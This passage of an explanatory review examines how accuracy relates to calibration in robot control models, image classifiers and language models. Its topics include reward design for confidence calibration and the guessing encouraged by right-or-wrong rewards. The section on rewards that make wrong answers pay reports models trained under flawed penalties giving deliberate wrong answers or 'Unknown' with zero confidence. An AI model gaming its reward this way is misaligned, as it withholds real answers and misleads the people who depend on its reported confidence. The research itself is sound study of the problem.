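OpenVLA and MolmoAct had lower ECE on the task sets where they succeeded more often, but NORA and UniVLA had their highest ECE where they succeeded most often. Zollo and Zemel suggest that the models' design may be responsible. The tokens in OpenVLA and MolmoAct correspond directly to movements such as turning the wrist, while NORA and UniVLA use compressed codes.

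The results can be described more simply using the arithmetic of ECE, and this simpler pattern may follow from that difference in design. UniVLA's ECE is higher than its error rate on every task set, as is NORA's on the Object set, so overconfidence alone cannot account for these ECEs. If each model's average confidence barely changed between task sets, OpenVLA, at about 0.92, would be overconfident on all four, and its ECE would fall as its success rate rose. NORA, at about 0.8, would be underconfident on the three easier sets and overconfident on "10", which would give the same order of ECEs as the table. Zollo and Zemel found that the match between average confidence and success rate explained only part of the pattern.

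Their comparison of other confidence measures fits this account. Using the highest token probability instead of the average raises confidence, and it lowered UniVLA's average ECE from 0.123 to 0.049 but raised OpenVLA's from 0.170 to 0.251. OpenVLA's average error rate was also 0.25, which suggests the highest probability was nearly always close to 1. With that measure, the more successful model would almost automatically have the lower ECE, even though the confidence carries hardly any information.

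Comparing robot models on the same tasks gives no consistent answer either. On "10", models with higher success rates had lower ECE, so the most successful model was also the best calibrated. On Spatial, UniVLA had the highest success rate but also the highest ECE, making it the worst calibrated, while OpenVLA had the lowest of both.

The number of combinations makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each model has only four task sets, so two unrelated measures would have a one in 24 chance of a perfect rank correlation in a given direction. Six of the 22 combinations are compressed copies of OpenVLA. With 12 bins and 500 trials, a perfectly calibrated model that succeeded 85% of the time would show an ECE of about 0.04 by chance, close to the lowest values in the table. The largest differences, such as the one between OpenVLA's 0.060 and 0.381, are much larger than that. All the tasks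 were simulated and resembled those used in training, so the results don't show how calibration would change with a worn gripper or an unfamiliar kitchen.

Calibration also depended on the timing of the confidence estimate. In tests on OpenVLA, it improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. Zollo and Zemel point out that a robot can assign high confidence to its next movement even after making a mistake it cannot undo.

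### Other tests of corruption accuracy

Several other papers from 2026 measured performance and calibration on damaged images. In *CRS-Bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 15 medical image encoders on skin, eye and chest images with blur, noise, compression and other damage. They used AUROC to measure discrimination, which is how well a model separates images with a condition from those without it. They report that damage can leave discrimination intact while making confidence less reliable, so a model that still separates sick from healthy patients on damaged images may give misleading probabilities.

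Clean AUROC was also not enough to choose an encoder. Lin and colleagues combined discrimination, calibration, robustness and the ability to learn from few labels into one score, which reversed the order of 21 of the 105 pairs of encoders compared with a ranking by AUROC alone. Because the score mixes all four properties, these reversals don't show how much a ranking by calibration alone would differ from the AUROC ranking.

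*COD10K-C* (2026) compares models that find camouflaged objects in photographs. On clean images, SINet-v2 had the lowest ECE, at 0.024, and RobustCODLite had 0.029. On corrupted images, SINet-v2's ECE rose to 0.039 and RobustCODLite's to 0.035. RobustCODLite also outlined objects more accurately under severe motion blur. This fits the idea that the more robust model is better calibrated on corrupted images, but the difference in ECE there is only 0.004 and the paper compares just four models.

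A training method can raise accuracy on corrupted images without improving calibration. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) introduces a training loss that gave higher accuracy on corrupted images than cross-entropy in all five settings tested, but lower expected calibration error (ECE) in only four. In the fifth, a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, ECE was 15.99% with the new loss, 15.89% with cross-entropy and 8.89% with focal loss.

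In *From Snow to Rain* (2026), classifiers trained with mild snow had lower calibration error on lightly snowy images, while those trained with heavy snow were two to three percentage points more accurate on the snowiest ones. Two of the classifiers trained with heavy snow were still about 76% accurate at the highest severity, far better than with ordinary training, but their calibration error was around 20%. If they were overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence was about 96%.

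## Language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. These probabilities resemble a classifier's, but users usually want to know whether a whole answer is right, and a model can word the same answer in many ways. Researchers therefore measure confidence in several ways, and accuracy and calibration can seem to conflict under one measure but not another.

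### What counts as confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, distinguish three kinds of confidence:

- Token-based confidence comes from the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, which the researcher multiplies or averages.
- Stated confidence is a number the model writes beside its answer, such as "80%".
- Consistency-based confidence is the share of repeated attempts at a question that end in the same answer.

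Token probabilities depend on an answer's wording as well as its content. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer. A model that divides its probability between them appears to have low confidence in both. But when a model reasons in writing first, the reasoning has usually settled on an answer before the model states it, so the answer's tokens have probabilities close to 1 even if the reasoning is wrong. Stated confidence avoids both problems, but models tend to give the same few numbers. Agreement between attempts only measures how repeatable an answer is, and a model can make the same mistake every time.

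Results for one kind of confidence need not hold for another. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured stated confidence and token probability in a model that answered 63.0% of a set of questions correctly. The ECE was similar for both, at 0.37 for stated confidence and 0.36 for token probability. But stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.50), while token probability did so moderately well (0.72). A similar model trained by Ma and colleagues had an average ECE of 0.37 with stated confidence and 0.25 with token probability. Tian and colleagues (2023), however, found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability in models trained on human feedback.

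### Base models and later training

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, hold conversations or reason, which is called post-training.

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5 answered questions accurately but was poorly calibrated. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues reported much better calibration in base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that each answer was a single token and the answers' wording did not matter. The larger models were almost always both more accurate and better calibrated. But when they compared tasks instead of models, they found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

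*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found the same trend with size in three families of models and exceptions in a fourth. Calibration can improve with size even when accuracy doesn't. On one language-understanding test, for example, all the models scored barely above chance, but the larger ones had lower confidence and ECE fell steadily with size.

Calibration on longer passages of text improves much more slowly. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared a model's average uncertainty about the next token while it writes with its average log-loss on real text. The two should be equal in a calibrated model. The gap shrank so slowly with scale that cutting it to a tenth would take about ten billion times as much data.

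Post-training can undo good calibration. The standard example is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), in which the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained model was less so. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar loss in a model trained on human feedback, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests, so the loss was mostly general overconfidence, as in many image networks. They warned that more intensive training might cause damage that a temperature could not repair. The stated confidence with an AUROC of 0.50 is such a case, because rescaling could lower it to match average accuracy but could not make it useful for finding mistakes.

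### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Developers now mainly use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model makes several attempts at a question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the attempts that earned higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for abstaining. If its best answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving that answer earns 0.3 on average. Any answer with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The reward is also the same whether the model's stated confidence is 30% or 99%.

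Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from this reward. If *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the combined reward is

$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2.$$

With a confidence of 0.30, the model receives a reward of 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 when it is right and −0.09 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.09. With a confidence of 0.99, it receives almost 1 when it is right but −0.98 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.39. The table includes two other rewards for comparison.

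| Response | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward minus Brier penalty | Reward minus double penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% answer, confidence 0.99 | 0.30 | −0.39 | −1.07 | −0.69 |
| 30% answer, confidence 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| Deliberately wrong, confidence 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the combined reward, the model's expected reward is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability of being right. If that probability is *p*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*, so a more accurate answer always earns more on average. Damani and colleagues proved this, along with a similar result for other bounded proper scoring rules. Log-loss is unbounded and can give the model an incentive to answer incorrectly.

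They tested the combined reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one version on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. They trained another on mathematics problems. Each cell gives accuracy and the ECE of stated confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA | Six other question sets, after HotpotQA training | Mathematics, after mathematics training |
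|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.40 | 56.1% / 0.39 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.46 | 72.9% / 0.26 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.21 | 72.7% / 0.10 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The right-or-wrong reward also lowered ECE on HotpotQA, but only because the model made fewer mistakes. The model's ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate, as it would if the model always reported full confidence. On the six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, again equal to the error rate.

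Prompting alone improved calibration only slightly. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

One version did lose accuracy as its calibration improved. Before training on mathematics, it was trained on examples of written uncertainty analysis. On unrelated questions, its ECE was 0.18, compared with 0.25 without this extra training, but its accuracy was 43.8% instead of 50.9%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the extra training made the model forget other skills.

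### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

The last two columns of the reward table show how a penalty can unintentionally encourage wrong answers. If the reward is the Brier penalty alone, the safest response is a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Doubling the penalty has the same effect on questions where an honest answer's chance of being right, *p*, is below 50%, because that answer then earns *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative.

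Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer with confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. The reward never favours a false confidence or a deliberate mistake if and only if

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad\text{for every } c, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0) \ge g(0),$$

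where *f*(0) and *g*(0) are the values as confidence approaches 0. The first condition makes the true chance of being right the best confidence to state. The second means that a right answer never earns less than a wrong one with the same confidence. The double penalty fails the second condition because, at a confidence of 0, a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one 0.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, after training with different rewards. It covers HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed and two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath.

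| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 62.7% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 53.1% |
| Minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 51.1% |
| Minus double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Minus log-loss | 20.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 61.1% | 19.2% | 31.7% | 33.1% |

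The double penalty reduced accuracy by more than half on the hard HotpotQA questions but by less than a sixth on the easy ones, as expected if the model stopped trying to answer mainly the questions it would probably have got wrong. Some models trained on rewards of this kind answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On BigMath, the double penalty did almost no harm, so a flawed reward doesn't always lead to bad behaviour.

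The hybrid reward in the last row punishes confident mistakes especially heavily and meets both conditions, yet accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was 20 points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward. In theory, meeting both conditions removes any advantage in failing deliberately, but training may still not find the best behaviour.

### The claim that the gradients conflict

The gradient of an objective is the direction of change in a model's weights that improves that objective fastest. Ma and colleagues argue that, in an overconfident model, the gradient for accuracy points partly against the gradient for calibration, so one training signal cannot improve both well.

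Their proof considers the possible responses to a single question. Each response *y* has a confidence φ(*y*), and *R*(*y*) is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong. They assume that right responses tend to have higher confidence. If *c* is the model's average confidence and ℓ is the calibration loss, the inner product of the two gradients, measured in a suitable geometry, is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R, \varphi).$$

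For an overconfident model, raising *c* raises the loss, so the derivative is positive. The covariance is positive by assumption, so the product is negative. This means that making right responses more common also makes confident responses more common when the model's average confidence is already too high.

This calculation treats accuracy as fixed, but training raises it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.95 when right and 0.85 when wrong. Its overall confidence is 0.88, which is 0.58 above its accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 50% and those two averages stay the same, overall confidence rises to 0.90, but the gap shrinks to 0.40.

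The same is true in general if the loss is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy. A small step along the accuracy gradient raises accuracy in proportion to the variance of *R*, and raises average confidence by that increase times the difference in average confidence between right and wrong responses. This difference cannot exceed 1, so confidence never rises faster than accuracy, and an overconfident model's gap cannot widen. The proof therefore shows that raising accuracy conflicts with lowering confidence towards the model's current accuracy, but not that it conflicts with calibration itself.

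Ma and colleagues' own results fit this reading. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward. Average ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.372 for stated confidence and from 0.311 to 0.248 for token probability. They also report that a measure of overconfidence alone rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probability. But by their formula, this measure adds up only part of the ECE, so it could not exceed 0.248 after training, and the reported increase is hard to interpret.

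#### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

A combined reward can still interfere with learning because it gives one score to the whole response. A right answer scores 0.99 if the model states a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.36 if it states 0.2, so the same good reasoning gets much less credit when the stated confidence is low.

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer separately from the stated confidence. The reward for the reasoning and answer tokens depends on whether the answer is right. The reward for the confidence tokens increases as the stated number gets closer to a target, which combines whether this answer was right with the share of right answers among eight attempts. If two of the eight are right and the two components have equal weight, the target is 0.625 for a right answer and 0.125 for a wrong one.

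Tan and colleagues object that DCPO's confidence reward, which uses the absolute distance from the target, is not a proper scoring rule. If a model got two of eight attempts right but could not tell which, it would earn the most reward by stating 0.125 every time, half its true success rate. DCPO still calibrated well in the experiments.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) later compared the same methods in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, also using Qwen3-8B and training problems from the same source. The table gives the average accuracy and ECE on the five sets of mathematics problems in Ma and colleagues' paper and on the eight in the later paper.

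| Training | Ma and colleagues, five sets | Later comparison, eight sets |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward, token probability | 60.4% / 0.248 | – |
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated confidence | 57.4% / 0.372 | 64.2% / 0.315 |
| Combined reward | 56.5% / 0.139 | 65.3% / 0.145 |
| DCPO | 60.8% / 0.128 | 64.7% / 0.122 |

In the first comparison, the model trained on the combined reward was 0.9 points less accurate than the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward when both had to state their confidence. The gap was 3.9 points when the right-or-wrong model did not have to, because stating its confidence lowered its accuracy by 3.0 points. The 0.9-point difference comes entirely from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two competition sets with 30 problems each. On the other three sets, the combined reward gave higher accuracy, by 1.6 to 3.0 points.

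In the later comparison, the combined reward did not reduce accuracy. On eight sets of general questions, the right-or-wrong reward, the combined reward and DCPO all gave an accuracy of about 44%, with ECEs of 0.52, 0.31 and 0.32, respectively.

The strongest remaining evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and calibration comes from programming. On three benchmarks, Ma and colleagues found an average accuracy of 51.4% and an ECE of 0.287 with the right-or-wrong reward, 48.2% and 0.186 with the combined reward, and 51.5% and 0.175 with DCPO.

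In these results, the conflict between accuracy and calibration comes from the training objective and its optimisation, not from the task. Models can achieve both high accuracy and much better calibration on the same questions, and any loss of accuracy depends on the form of the reward, the data and the details of training. The models compared had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial models.

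### Joint improvement in ranking

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, also report improving accuracy and calibration together, but they use "calibration" to mean how well confidence ranks correct responses above incorrect ones, measured as AUROC among several responses to the same question. They base confidence on perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to its own tokens and cannot be read directly as the probability that a response is correct.

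They found that this ranking got worse during ordinary training, even as accuracy rose. The right-or-wrong reward treats all right responses to a question alike, whether or not the model already has more confidence in them than in the wrong ones. Their method, CAPO, instead compares pairs of right and wrong responses and changes the model most where the wrong response has the higher confidence. It also excludes right responses to which the original model gives a very low probability, because they may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses to which that model gives a very high probability, because they may contain only a small error.

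On AIME 2025, CAPO raised the ranking score from 0.54 with ordinary training to 0.79 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 0.63 to 0.78 for a 1.5-billion-parameter version. Accuracy was similar or higher. When the 7B model chose among several of its attempts partly by confidence, its accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 was 38.3%, compared with 33.3% after ordinary training.

This is good evidence that a model can become more accurate without getting worse at recognising right answers. It doesn't settle the dispute over ECE, because good ranking doesn't guarantee a low ECE.

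### Confidence habits from before training

A reward can only change behaviour that a model produces during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, which compared DCPO with the combined reward, found that three open models gave confidences below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses before reinforcement learning, even though many answers were wrong. Training therefore has few chances to reward low confidence. The paper proves that the training signal for each confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model states that value.

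Even after training with the combined reward, the model's accuracy was 39.1 points lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

The remedy, CalibSFT, is an extra training stage before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each training question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 attempts are right, the targets are 0.7 for the right ones and 0.2 for the wrong ones, which average to the success rate of 0.4. The model then trains on a balanced range of targets, learning confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the right ones.

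Applying CalibSFT first improved average accuracy and ECE for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested, on both mathematics and general questions. On the eight mathematics sets, the combined reward gave an accuracy of 67.2% and an ECE of 0.086 with CalibSFT, compared with 65.3% and 0.145 without it. Some of the miscalibration that seemed to result from reasoning was therefore already present in the models.

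### Guessing instead of abstaining

The combined reward improves calibration but does little to encourage a model to say "I don't know", because an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average, while abstaining earns at most 0.

To favour abstention, a scoring rule must penalise wrong answers. Tan and colleagues describe a scheme by Kalai and colleagues (2026) in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a chosen threshold. With *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.4 on average and the model should abstain. With *t* = 0.2, a wrong answer loses 0.25 and the same answer earns 0.125 on average, so the model should give it.

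Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. The firm takes the factual questions that the model did not answer correctly and calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining.

The firm calls this share the "hallucination rate". It measures willingness to abstain, not calibration. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first gets 24 of the other 40 wrong and abstains on 16, so its rate is 60%. The second gets 2 wrong and abstains on 38, so its rate is 5%. Suppose also that the first gives all 84 of its answers a confidence of 0.71, and the second gives all 62 of its answers a confidence of 0.70. The first is calibrated, because 71% of its answers are right, while the second has an ECE of about 0.27, because 97% of its answers are right. The first model is therefore better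 calibrated despite its much higher hallucination rate.

### Stable answers and confidence

A language model is usually called robust if its answers don't change under rewording, typing errors or deliberate attacks. Current models often lack this robustness. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) reports that small changes to a question's wording can alter the model's answer and stated confidence even when the meaning stays the same, and that common defences mostly fail. These results show that stated confidence is fragile, but they don't show that models with steadier answers are better calibrated.

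If a model's answer changes when a question is reworded, there is reason to doubt it. Consider a model that gives one answer to half the wordings of a question and a different answer to the rest. If only one answer can be right, the model is correct at most half the time, so an average confidence of 0.9 must be too high. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, build a theory on this kind of mismatch between unstable answers and high confidence.

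However, a stable answer may still be wrong. Suppose a model gives the same answer to every wording of each of 100 questions and is right on 60 of them. If agreement across wordings serves as the model's confidence, it is always 1 and the ECE is 0.40.

Reinforcement learning can push language models towards putting all their probability on one response. Ma and colleagues show that a model can earn the highest right-or-wrong reward this way if the response is correct. Spreading the probability over several correct responses would earn just as much, so the reward neither requires nor prevents this collapse. On new questions, the model may then be as consistent when it is wrong as when it is right.

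Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, tried to prevent the collapse by training Qwen3-8B to give several answers at once, each with its own confidence. On a medical dataset, its lists contained more correct diagnoses than repeated attempts by a model trained to give one answer with a confidence. The multi-answer model's first answer was right less often on that dataset (43% compared with 55%) but more often on programming problems (48% compared with 27%).
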